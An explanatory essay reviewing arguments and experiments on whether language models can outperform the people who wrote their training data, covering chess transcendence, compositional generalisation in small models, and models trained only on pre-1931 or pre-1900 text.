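Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting text can take more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list picked 61 and 53, multiplied them, and wrote "3233, 61, 53". A model that processes text from left to right receives 3233 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. If the primes have 300 digits each, a laptop can multiply them in an instant, but no published method could factor the product in a practical amount of time on existing computers.

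Most of Yudkowsky's examples are more ordinary. Scientists writing a results section only have to report what happened, while a model predicting that section has to work out how the experiment would go. Authors may spend days revising a passage, while the model gets a fixed and fairly small number of computing steps for each token. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting those mistakes requires knowing the person very well. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who can portray someone's errors correctly without being equally error-prone herself.

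The AGI Friday newsletter borrows another example from Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Doctors keep case notes on a new disease. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever. A model can predict the word "fever" in the notes because coughs and fevers often appear together in text. But to keep getting better at such predictions, it eventually needs something like a theory of the disease, which none of the doctors has.

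Yudkowsky also wrote that the model's task is harder than being a human. A commenter on his post objected that this compares unlike things, because human brains predict too, by anticipating sensory input, and doing that perfectly would be about as hard as predicting the web perfectly. Yudkowsky agreed that neither task is harder in the abstract, and said he had only meant to answer people who think that imitating human text cannot make a system smarter than the people who wrote it. Scott Alexander draws the same parallel between brains and language models in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*.

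Another reader raises a more serious objection. Perfect prediction would take superhuman ability, but that gives no reason to think a network of realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of data, will come close to predicting perfectly. Networks will predict those 600-digit products badly because they won't be able to factor them. Yudkowsky's examples refute the premise by showing that training keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, but they don't show that any model exceeds that level.

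### Where the text comes from

Cleo Nardo, a writer on AI safety, instead disputes the premise that people produced the text. The web contains many games that the chess program Stockfish played against itself. A person may have uploaded them, but Stockfish plays better than any human, and a model would have to play equally well to predict its moves well. People also record tides, share prices and protein sequences that they could not have predicted. Nardo therefore suggests treating the text as the work of the whole universe, with humans as the part that types it.

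This is correct, and Nardo doesn't claim that a model will learn all of it. But programs like Stockfish exist only for certain tasks, and a model that matches one of them has not done anything new. For other tasks, such as planning a research programme, the best available training examples come from humans.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers quoted a different reply by Janus, a pseudonymous writer who describes language models as simulators. Janus thinks that what a model can learn is limited by "the conditional structure of the universe" that all the examples together imply, not by the best single game or essay in the data. This contradicts the premise that predicting the whole collection takes no more ability than its most capable contributor has. By analogy, if a hundred travellers each describe one road between two neighbouring towns, a reader can combine their accounts into a map and work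 out the shortest route across the country, even if none of the travellers has ever made the journey. Janus added that this kind of knowledge may be hard to extract.

### Prediction and truth

In August 2025, AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that scaling up pretraining would not be enough to produce superintelligence, because a larger model comes closer to the actual distribution of web text, which contains no superintelligent behaviour. Making the model larger might even be counterproductive, since a half-trained model might generalise beyond its data and then stop doing so as its predictions improve, much as children say "goed" for a while before they learn "went".

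Suppose a model contained a solution to the alignment problem. Millidge points out that the solution would still be a bad prediction of what follows the prompt "The solution to alignment is", because the model has also learned that people on the web constantly write that nobody has solved alignment. Writing the prompt as the opening of a textbook from 2050 doesn't help much, because on today's web such text comes mostly from people discussing prompts and from eccentric forums. A prompt can steer a model towards a kind of text that exists, but no existing text contains the new knowledge. A prompt detailed enough to produce the answer might already contain most of it.

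After fine-tuning on instructions, the model predicts what a helpful person answering questions would write, rather than what a random web user would write. But that person isn't omniscient either, and if asked about alignment would probably reply that it is a challenging problem with no agreed solution. Millidge thinks better prediction brings a model closer to the truth only up to a point, because the model first improves by learning facts and later by learning exactly how people get things wrong.

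Millidge defends the premise about the model's output but does not insist on a limit to what the model knows. He thinks language models probably contain some discoveries that nobody has extracted. He is unsure whether predicting people is enough to reach human-level ability.

His argument works best for prompts where the likely continuation depends on what people believe. Where it depends on what happened, as with the bat farmer's fever, the most accurate prediction is usually also the true one. A researcher could describe an experiment that nobody has run, in the ordinary style of a scientific paper, and have the model continue with the results. The web is full of papers like that, so this prompt doesn't have the problem of the textbook from 2050. (It has a smaller one, because journals prefer to publish positive results, and the model will have learned that as well.)

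However, another of Millidge's objections applies even here. Observations often fit many causal explanations, and then even a perfect reasoner can only divide its belief among them. Scientists run experiments to rule some out, which a model in pretraining cannot do.

A model that predicts the doctors' case notes well may still not learn which medicine helps, although the newsletter suggests that a good enough predictor would. Suppose there are 1,000 severe cases, of which 900 get a certain drug, and 1,000 mild cases, of which 100 get it. The drug cuts deaths from 40% to 30% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. Then 275 of the 1,000 patients who took the drug die, compared with 130 of the 1,000 who didn't. If the notes leave out how ill each patient was at the start, a model can predict deaths quite well from them but can't learn that the drug works, however many notes it is trained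 on.

Web text includes reports of controlled trials, so a language model is better off than one that reads only case notes, but it can't commission new trials. Millidge accepts that a model could become superintelligent by predicting data full of superintelligent behaviour, so he sees the problem as where to get such data. He thinks reinforcement learning can supply some of it, in areas where somebody or something can judge the results.

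### Chess players rated below 1500

Nobody has to use a model's predictions unaltered. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a separate procedure picks one of them. At temperature 1, it picks each token exactly as often as the model's probabilities indicate, while lower temperatures favour the likelier tokens. At temperature T, the procedure raises each probability $p_i$ to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

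$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose that in some chess position, players choose the best move 40% of the time and each of six mistakes 10% of the time. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly will play the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities, which gives 0.16 for the best move and 0.01 for each mistake, and then divides them by their total, 0.22. The model therefore plays the best move about 73% of the time. Near temperature zero, it almost always plays the best move, because that is the players' most common choice.

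Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether this works in practice. They trained networks with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a free chess website, capping the players' ratings at 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data contained the moves and results as text, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate the networks, each one played 300 games against Stockfish at three of its weaker settings.

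At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 points above their opponent scores about 95%. The networks beat their caps only at low temperatures, which agrees with a result Zhang and colleagues proved for the case where each player is equally likely to have supplied any given move. In that case, the model's unaltered prediction is an average over the players, and an average can't be better than the best of them.

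Much of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the network with the cap of 1000, lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This is what one would expect if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and occasionally a terrible one.

The experiment refutes the strong form of the claim that a model cannot outperform the best contributor to its data. It also counts against the weak form, because the networks had no verifier and did no search. (A related effect can occur when a large model learns from a weaker model's labels.)

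The network with the cap of 1500, however, did not exceed its cap. Zhang and colleagues think the reason is a lack of diversity in the data. They suggest that players rated 1000 play like players rated 1500 who make random mistakes, but that the difference between 1500 and 2000 is not just random mistakes. They did find that players' choices varied less as the cap rose, though they could measure this only in positions that occurred over 100 times, which excludes most of the middle of the game. But none of the three networks got much beyond 1500, so perhaps a network of this size can't play much better than that without seeing the board. Training larger networks on the same games would help distinguish the two explanations.

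The chess games also bear on an argument by Yann LeCun, which one of Yudkowsky's readers defended in the comments. A model that generates text has to continue from its own earlier output, so each mistake takes it further from the human text it learned from. If each token had a 0.1% chance of containing a fatal mistake, only 37% of 1,000-token answers would be free of one. The argument assumes that the model never recovers, but human writers constantly notice and fix their mistakes. The chess networks also had to continue from their own earlier moves, and they still outplayed the people they had learned from.

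### When the players share a mistake

Voting helps only if the right answer is more popular than any single wrong one. Suppose 40% of players still find the best move, but 50% fall for the same tempting capture and 10% play something else. The table compares how often the model plays the best move in this case and in the earlier example.

| Temperature | Six separate mistakes, 10% each | One shared mistake at 50%, another at 10% |
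|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 38% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 29% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 10% |

When most players share a mistake, lowering the temperature makes the model repeat it more reliably. More games from the same kind of players won't help. The correction has to come from somewhere else, such as the wins and losses in the games that the program AlphaZero played against itself. And if nobody in the data has the right answer, as with an unsolved research problem, there is no correct answer for a lower temperature to make more likely. Zhang and colleagues say that their networks only removed errors, and that this is no evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts could not.

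### Experts who know different things

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied several ways other than voting to combine contributors, using simulated experts who write about a fictional world. The researchers kept the structure of a real database of facts but replaced all the names with invented ones, so a model could not have learned the answers beforehand.

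The first experiment used random errors. Each of 100 experts knew a random 20% of the facts and wrote false statements about the rest. GPT-2, a small language model, was trained on their writing and answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. The correct answer was usually the most common one because the experts' errors were spread over many alternatives. If 80 experts spread their wrong answers to a question over 40 false alternatives, each alternative gets about two votes, while the correct answer gets 20 from the experts who know it.

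Because real people often share misconceptions, Abreu and colleagues also tried using data from specialists, who wrote more about what they knew. Suppose that a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On an even mix of questions, each scores 60%. Suppose also that the lawyer wrote 80% of the legal text and the cryptographer wrote 80% of the text on codes. A model that predicts this text perfectly will be right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time, even at temperature 1. The earlier proof about averages doesn't apply, because the two experts aren't equally likely to have written about a given question.

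Abreu and colleagues proved that for a model to beat both of two experts, a and b, in this way, the following must hold:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big] > 0.$$

Here $r_a(x)$ is how well expert a does on question x, and $g_a(x)$ is the probability that expert a is the one who wrote about it. On average, experts who know more about a subject must also write more about it. In the experiments, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but the model still got nearly everything right if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own subjects.

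In the example, the model beats the lawyer on the mixture of questions, but on legal questions it scores 78% and the lawyer scores 90%. A model that knows every field about as well as its specialists would be more capable overall than any one person, and extremely useful. But a superintelligence has to beat the specialists at their own subjects, and pooling what they know is not enough to achieve that.

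The last experiment comes closest to Janus's idea, because it used questions that no single expert could answer. One expert might know only who founded a company and another only where that person was born, so neither could name the birthplace of the company's founder. The researchers trained a billion-parameter model on the single facts and 80,000 examples of two-step questions that one expert could answer alone. It learned nearly all the single facts. On questions that required facts from two experts, it scored 34%, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. When it wrote out the intermediate step, such as the founder's name, it scored over 60%.

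So the model produced correct answers that none of its experts knew. But even with the intermediate step written out, it got many questions wrong despite having learned both facts it needed. Without that step, its score rose steadily with the number of two-step examples in training, but a set of experts can supply only a limited number. The experiment also tested only one kind of combination, and the training data contained tens of thousands of examples of it. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework does not cover the discovery of entirely new skills.

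## Experiments on small models whose training data is fully known

Abreu and colleagues generated every expert's text themselves, so they knew that no single expert could answer their two-step questions. Other researchers have used the same kind of control over training data to measure how performance changes as tasks differ more from that data. They invent a task, write a program that generates examples of it, and train a network from scratch on some of those examples. The network starts out with random numbers, so it cannot have learned the held-out examples elsewhere. The researchers then test it on new examples that differ from the training examples in a known way. This turns the three-digit addition example into an experiment in which the researchers set the boundary before seeing the results.

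### Combining separately learned skills

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained transformers with 9.5 million parameters on numbers instead of text. Each training sequence listed inputs and a hidden function's values for them, and the model had to predict the value for the next input. Every sequence used a new function, so the model had to work out the function from the examples in that sequence. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model learns from the examples in its input while its parameters stay fixed.

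In one training set, half of the functions were weighted sums of all 20 input numbers, and the other half used only two of the 20. A model trained on this mixture did about as well on each kind as a model trained on that kind alone, so it had learned to recognise which kind it was given. Models trained on only one kind did badly on the other, although both kinds are linear functions.

The researchers then trained a model on straight lines and sine waves and tested it on weighted sums of the two. It predicted well when the sum was nearly a line or nearly a wave, but erratically when both contributed substantially. They also tested sine waves with unusual frequencies. In training, the frequencies averaged 1 and were hardly ever below 0.01 or above 5. The model did well on common frequencies but got much worse as the frequencies became rarer.

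These models had clearly not learned to add functions together, but nothing in their training had rewarded them for it. When every training function is either a pure line or a pure wave, the best strategy is to identify which kind the examples come from, and that strategy gives no answer when the examples fit neither. So a model can master its training distribution and still fail a short way outside it. The experiment doesn't show whether a model trained on some kinds of sums could handle others.

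Zhao, Tan and colleagues tested compositional generalisation more directly in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025). They studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters from scratch to apply two operations to strings of two to six letters. One operation replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so that APPLE becomes PPLEA. In each problem, the model had to apply two operations in a row.

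The models got every test problem entirely right when it used a pair of operations from the training data. When three of the four possible pairs were in the training data and the test used the fourth, they got 0.01% right. When the test used an operation that was missing from the training data, they got none right. We can learn little about the models from this last result, because no learner, including a person, can perform an operation without having seen what it does.

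The failure on the fourth pair is more informative because the errors suggest a cause. When two moves in a row were missing from the training data, the models always performed the first move correctly but almost always gave the wrong final answer. In training, a replacement followed every initial move, so a model could get those examples right without reading the second instruction. Zhao and colleagues report that the models fell back on the most similar pair from training. In another test, the models were trained only on "replace, then move" and asked to "move, then replace". They always wrote the wrong intermediate step but reached the right answer. The order of these two operations doesn't affect the result, so the models had evidently applied them in the order used in training.

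Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, and they report similar fragility when the length of the problems or the format of the questions changes. They also prove a bound on the test error:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat R_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on n training examples, B is the largest possible loss, and Δ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. In the tests on missing pairs, the training and test problems do not overlap, so Δ is 1, its maximum. The right-hand side is then at least 2B, so the bound rules out nothing, as with Ben-David and colleagues' bound for the six-digit sums.

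The scores on this one combination of familiar operations are as bad as the strong form of the claim about distance predicts. But three pairs of operations put very little pressure on a model to learn the operations as separate parts. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on data that included the unseen kind of problem, a portion of 0.015% was generally enough for the models to learn it quickly. This gives little support to the weak form of the claim, which says that recovering lost performance takes much more data.

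### New curves and new programs

The letter experiments hold out whole operations or pairs of operations, so they measure distance from the training data only coarsely. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) built a task in which they could calculate how far each test problem was from the nearest training example. The model receives 1,000 points on a curve and must write a program that produces the curve. Each program is a formula in one variable with at most six operations, such as x sin x − exp(cos x). The allowed operations are addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root. The researchers listed all such formulas and discarded those that gave too few valid values, which left about 7 million.

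They measured the distance between two programs in two ways. Semantic distance compares the shapes of the curves. Syntactic distance compares the structure of the formulas by breaking each into small overlapping pieces and checking which pieces they share. For instance, x + sin x and sin x + x have a semantic distance of zero although they are written differently.

The three training sets each contained a million programs but differed in how the researchers sampled them. For the Semantic set, they favoured programs whose curves had few close neighbours, so unusual curves were better represented. For the Syntactic set, they favoured programs with unusual structures. For the Diverse set, they sampled evenly across distinct functions and could include several ways of writing each one.

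In the first experiment, all three training sets covered the same range of programs and differed only in how common each kind was, which Voigt and colleagues call a shift in density. They trained a transformer on each set and tested it on 1,000 unseen programs of each type. The table gives pass@1, the share of curves for which a single attempt produced a correct program, averaged over five runs.

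| Training set | Diverse test | Semantic test | Syntactic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |
| Semantic | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Syntactic | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |

The model that trained on the Semantic set had the best score on its own kind of test, but its score fell by two thirds on the other two. The model that trained on the Diverse set scored about the same on all three, and even beat the Syntactic model on the Syntactic test. Voigt and colleagues attribute this to the Diverse set's broad coverage of both curves and structures. That may be right, but the supplement to their paper shows that the Diverse programs cluster around the most common curves and structures, while the other two sets extend further into the unusual ones. Training on wide variation in one respect evidently does not prepare a model for variation in another.

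The second experiment tested extrapolation outside the support of the training data. The researchers drew a boundary around the 80% of programs closest to the centre of the collection, trained only on programs inside it, and tested on unseen programs from both sides. When they drew the boundary by the shape of the curve, it made no difference, and the model got 13.1% right on either side. When they drew it by structure, pass@1 fell from 18.8% inside to 13.0% outside. (The drop of "over 30%" in the paper's abstract is relative, and amounts to about six percentage points.)

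Voigt and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model has to produce. A curve unlike any in training can still come from familiar pieces of formula in a familiar arrangement, and the model had learned how those pieces relate to shapes. A formula with an unfamiliar structure requires the model to write something it has never written before. The difference between a new three-digit sum and a six-digit one is much the same.

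A score of 13% outside the boundary is far better than guessing among millions of formulas, so on this measure of distance the result counts against the strong form of the claim and supports the weak form. The outer programs may simply be harder, which would lower the score regardless of their distance from the training data, and no second model was trained on them for comparison. But the score may also overstate what the model can do outside the boundary, because any program that produced the right curve counted as correct. The model could therefore sometimes solve a problem with an unfamiliar structure by finding a familiar formula for the same curve.

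A stricter version of the experiment reduced that second problem by keeping only the shortest formula for each curve. The best score in the density test then fell from about 30% to about 2%, and the relative drop at the structural boundary grew from 30% to 56%. Voigt and colleagues conclude that the models had relied on seeing the same function written in different ways. But the stricter version also used only 100,000 training programs instead of a million, which could account for some of the fall. The scores at the structural boundary were also very low, at 0.4% and 0.2%, so the 56% drop is a difference of only about 0.2 percentage points.

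The researchers also varied the size of the models, from two layers to eight. Larger models did better on every test, but performance rose only with the logarithm of computing power, so each tenfold increase added the same number of percentage points. For new curves, the scores inside and outside the boundary rose together. For new structures, the gap between the two scores widened in percentage points. Giving the model more attempts did not close this gap. With ten attempts per curve, it solved 41.6% of the problems inside the structural boundary and 30.5% of those outside.

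Voigt and colleagues see this as a fundamental bottleneck and recommend combining such models with search methods that can propose new structures. The persistent gap is decent evidence of such a bottleneck. The logarithmic growth is weaker evidence, because scores inside the boundary also grew logarithmically, so the slow growth is not specific to going beyond the data.

When the test programs came from a different distribution, those the models solved were, on average, closer to a training example than those they failed, much as Bonnasse-Gahot had found with images. Most failed attempts were still valid formulas, and many produced curves close to the right one. Voigt and colleagues describe this as fuzzy retrieval from the training data rather than "composition from first principles". That is plausible for these models, which had to write the whole formula at once, but the researchers did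 not test models that could write out intermediate steps first.

### When a general rule is the cheaper one

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, looked for the conditions under which a network learns a general rule. In their task, the model is given one complete pattern, either ABA (such as "cup fox cup") or ABB ("cup fox fox"), then the first two items of another, and has to supply the third. After "cup fox fox, pen hat", the answer is "hat". The experiments used arbitrary tokens in place of these example words. The models had the same design as the smallest GPT-2, with 86 to 94 million parameters depending on vocabulary size.

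In one experiment, half of the tokens appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B. A model could then identify the pattern from the third token alone if it had memorized which half each token belonged to. Li and Webb then tested the models with the halves swapped. A model that relied on memorization would now pick the wrong pattern, while one that compared the third token with the first would still pick the right one. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the models did well on ordinary test problems but failed the swapped ones. With larger vocabularies, they did well on both.

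A rough calculation suggests why. A list of which half each token belongs to takes one bit per token, or 100 bits for the small vocabulary and 10,000 bits for a vocabulary of 10,000. The instruction to compare the third token with the first is about the same length at any vocabulary size, so with enough tokens it takes fewer bits than the list.

This result also refutes the strong form of the claim about distance when distance is measured by probability under the training distribution. Every swapped problem puts tokens in roles they never had in training, so these problems have a probability of zero, but the models with large vocabularies still solved them. If distance is measured by which comparisons a problem requires, the swapped problems are not new.

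Li and Webb also looked for the rule inside the networks. They recorded the internal activity at the third token, averaged it over many ABA problems, and did the same for ABB. In the middle of a new problem, they subtracted one average from the activity and added the other, leaving the tokens unchanged. If a network represents the pattern separately from the tokens, its answer should change to the one the other pattern would give.

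When tokens had no fixed roles, the answers flipped in none of the trials with a vocabulary of 50, in 5% with 100, and in nearly all with 500 or more. With 100 tokens, increasing the number of different patterns from two to ten raised the flip rate from 5% to 95%. The flip rate also rose with the number of distinct training problems, from near zero with 200 to 100% with 100,000 or more. The network's design mattered much less. Even a simpler network without attention, the mechanism that a transformer uses to relate tokens to each other, reached 100% in all five runs, though it took about twice as long to learn the task.

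Networks with only 50 or 100 tokens did eventually develop the general mechanism when training continued far beyond the point where they had mastered the task, so a network's solution can change after it has learned the task. The flip rate also did not always agree with the swapped test. In one series of models, it fell to near zero when every token had a fixed role, yet models with large vocabularies passed the swapped test under that same condition. A low flip rate may therefore not mean that a network lacks a general rule.

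Restricting the text a model can see, like giving it more varied data, can make it abandon a shortcut. Yang and colleagues compared ordinary models with recursive ones, which worked on the same problems but solved each subproblem in a fresh context, so they could not see the text that made shortcuts possible. The experiments used networks with about 10.65 million parameters and nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), where only the last digit of each result counts. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, keeping the last digit leaves 6, and adding 1 gives 7. The training problems had at most 595 tokens of working, and both kinds of model were almost perfect on new problems within that range.

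On problems that needed 1.25 to 1.5 times as much working as the training limit, the ordinary model got 24.5% right and the recursive model got 99.3%. On problems that needed more than five times the limit, the ordinary model got 9.7% and the recursive model 76.4%. Most answers are a single digit, so 9.7% is no better than guessing.

Part of this comes from how these networks represent position. They learn a separate set of numbers for each position in a text, and the ordinary model had no training on positions much beyond 600. The recursive model rarely needed those positions because its separate contexts were short.

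Better evidence comes from training sets in which the researchers planted a shortcut. In one, an intermediate value from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer, but in the test problems it no longer did. The ordinary model got 100% right on new problems where the shortcut still worked, but only 7% on the test problems, and it gave that intermediate value as its answer to 93% of them. The recursive model had no access to the value when it computed the final answer, and it got 87% of the test problems right. Across six such training sets, the ordinary model got at most 15% of the test problems right and the recursive model at least 86%.

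Zhao and colleagues had proposed that performance depends on how far a problem is from the training data, rather than on a model's architecture or scale. Yang and colleagues' two models were trained on the same problems and were nearly the same size, but their scores differed enormously. This is consistent with the proposal if distance is measured by the input each model receives. A long calculation is unfamiliar to the ordinary model, but the recursive model receives it as a series of short, familiar ones. The recursive model also did worse when those pieces were longer than any in training. Excluding the problems that contained such pieces raised its score in the longest group from 76% to 85%.

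All this fits the preference for short rules that learning theorists often assume, because a general rule is shorter than a list of special cases when the data is varied enough. Training only on three-digit sums does not favor a method that continues past the third column. But if the training text contains sums of three, five, eight and twelve digits, one routine that works for any length is shorter than four separate routines. Hiding irrelevant text has a similar effect, because it removes the shortcuts that depend on that text.

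However, the training data has to vary in whatever respect the test changes. Zhao and colleagues could draw on up to 309 million different strings of letters but at most three pairs of operations, and their models learned to handle arbitrary strings but not arbitrary pairs. None of these studies measured the length of the rules inside its networks, so this explanation is only inferred from how the networks behaved.

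### From small models to large ones

It is uncertain how much of this applies to models trained on a large part of everything people have written. Voigt and colleagues acknowledge that formulas with six operations do not capture the complexity of real software, and that their measure of semantic distance would be hard to extend to general programming languages, where a program may never finish running. Li and Webb say it is unclear how the process they observed would unfold in large models, with mixed data, long training and post-training. Their networks developed the components that researchers have found in large language models for inferring a pattern from an example, but applied the pattern to new tokens in a different way.

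Zhao and colleagues claim that their findings apply more broadly, because they got consistent results with hundreds of models, including existing language models of 8 and 14 billion parameters that they fine-tuned. But only the models they trained from scratch have fully known training data, and those models were at an unusual disadvantage. Training a network only on three pairs of operations gives it no evidence that instructions apply one at a time, whereas web text includes many recipes, manuals and programs in which they do.

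The small experiments support two different predictions about models trained on internet-scale data. Voigt and colleagues think that almost every benchmark problem lies close to some example in a training set that large, so apparent reasoning is often just interpolation between nearby examples. Li and Webb's results suggest that such varied data should make general rules take less capacity to store than lists of cases, and therefore more likely to develop. Both predictions could be true, for different skills. To find out which prediction holds for which skills, researchers would need large models whose training data has a known limit in at least one respect, such as a cutoff date.

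## Language models trained only on old text

A model trained only on text from before a certain date has a known limit of this kind. Text from before 1931 cannot describe the Turing machine, the abstract computer that Alan Turing proposed in 1936, or xerography, which Chester Carlson patented in 1942. If a current model explains how to copy a page using static electricity, it has almost certainly read about the method. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, point out that apparent foresight in such a model may just be memorised hindsight. A model trained only on text from before 1931 would have to work the method out for itself, unless later text had leaked into its training data.

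Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested an ambitious test of this sort. He asked whether a model with training data up to 1911 could discover general relativity independently, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. If pretraining alone got it there, this would refute the strong form of the claim that a model cannot outperform the people who wrote its data, because none of them had the theory. Whether it would also refute the strong claim about distance depends on how one measures distance. By 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers had measured a drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't explain. The theory would be new, but many of its ingredients would not. (Much of that literature was not in English, which matters because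 the main models of this kind have trained mostly on English text.)

### talkie and the Python test

The experiments so far are much more modest. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same design and amount of computation.

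The researchers wanted to know whether a model with no knowledge of digital computers could learn to program from examples. They used HumanEval, a standard set of short exercises in Python, a programming language that dates from 1991. They tested pairs of old-text and modern models of increasing size. For each exercise, the model received a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples and had 100 attempts to write a correct program. The old-text models did far worse than the modern ones, whose training data included code, but improved slowly and steadily with scale. Their correct programs were all either single simple lines, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to one of the examples.

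The model's most interesting success was writing a function to decode a cipher. The prompt contained the encoding function, which moves each letter of a message five places along the alphabet. It numbers the letters from 0 to 25, adds 5, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 26, so that the alphabet wraps around. For example, y is number 24. Adding 5 gives 29, which leaves a remainder of 3, the number for d. Decoding subtracts 5 instead, which takes d from 3 to −2, and this wraps around to 24, or y. The model got this right by copying the encoding line and changing one plus sign to a minus sign.

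Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the model had 100 attempts. The line contains three plus or minus signs, and only one should be changed. Suppose a model with no understanding usually copies the line exactly, but flips one of the three signs at random in 5% of attempts. It would be right in about 1.7% of attempts, which gives it an 81% chance of writing at least one correct program in a hundred. It would help to know how often the model changed the right sign and how often it changed a wrong one. Ciphers that shift the alphabet are also ancient, so the model's training text may well have explained how to reverse one, in which case only the Python notation was new to it.

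Still, the model produced working programs in a language that did not exist when its training text was written. If no later text had leaked into its training data, this counts against the strongest version of the claim about distance, under which it should have got nothing right. The comparison with the modern models supports the weak form. The twin shows that a network of this size can do better when its training data includes code, but talkie performed about as well as the twin on tests of language understanding and numeracy. The comparison does not measure how much data it would take to close the gap. Fine-tuning talkie on Python and counting the examples it needs to catch up would measure this.

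The improvement with scale is hard to interpret without knowing which kinds of programs account for it. If larger models get better only at copying an example and changing one character, we can infer little from the trend about whether they will ever write longer programs of their own. Levine and colleagues hoped to release a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in summer 2026. Their page still listed it as planned in mid-September, and *Chronologic* (2026), a September study of how well language models represent the past, tested the 13-billion-parameter version. No results from the larger model seem to have appeared.

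### A physics test for a model from before 1900

Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis comes closer to the test Hassabis proposed, though with a much smaller model. Its model, GPT-1900, has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text. According to the model card for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the prompts describe experimental observations that nineteenth-century physics cannot explain, and the model has to reason about why the old theory fails.

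One of these is the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. With many metals, faint ultraviolet light does this but red light never does, however bright it is. If light were only a wave, a sufficiently bright red lamp should also work. Einstein explained the difference in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in packets whose size depends on the colour. Other prompts deal with radioactive decay and the light that hot objects give off.

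Before posing these questions to the model, Hla continued its pretraining on physics texts, fine-tuned it on physics questions, and then used reinforcement learning with rewards for physics reasoning. The card gives this version a peak score during training of 0.58 on his physics evaluation, but does not state the scale. A peak score is somewhat flattering, because the best of many noisy measurements is usually partly luck. Hla calls this version an earlier milestone, warns that it should only be expected to do well on physics prompts, and says that a later version performs best.

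The bigger problem is that whoever designs a reward for explaining the photoelectric effect already knows the explanation. If answers that mention packets of energy score better than answers that don't, the model will learn to mention them, even if its training text contains nothing about quantum theory. The cutoff date then applies to the text but not to the rewards. A cleaner experiment would reward the model only on problems that physicists had solved before 1900 and test it on problems they solved later.

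### How researchers look for leaks

Later information can also get into the text itself. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book reissued in 1960 with a new preface. Levine and colleagues report that talkie can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, although they call models like theirs "contamination-free by construction". An earlier version with 7 billion parameters clearly contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. They had filtered the text with a classifier that detects anachronistic phrases, but it missed some documents.

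Luo and colleagues built a model called TypewriterLM, with 7.24 billion parameters and text up to 1913, and tried to measure such leaks. They collected 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia. Their first measure is how much the description of an event surprises a model:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\ln P(\text{description})}{\ln 2 \times \text{length in bytes}}.$$

Here P is the probability that the model assigns to the description, which includes the year. For events before its cutoff, talkie averages 1.14 bits per byte, so a 100-byte description takes 114 bits. For events after the cutoff, a description of the same length takes about 160 bits. The averages for TypewriterLM and GPT-1900 also rise, while those of a modern model change comparatively little over the same centuries. This is good evidence that most of the later text is missing from the older models'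 training data, but a few leaks could easily go unnoticed in an average over hundreds of events.

The second measure is recall. The researchers described an event without its date and asked each model to identify the event and say when it took place. They used a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to grade the answers. The strict criterion required the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question. Under the relaxed criterion, a correct detail was enough. The table gives the results for the versions that can answer questions.

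| Model | Last year of text | Events before the cutoff (strict) | Events after it (strict) | Events after it (relaxed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
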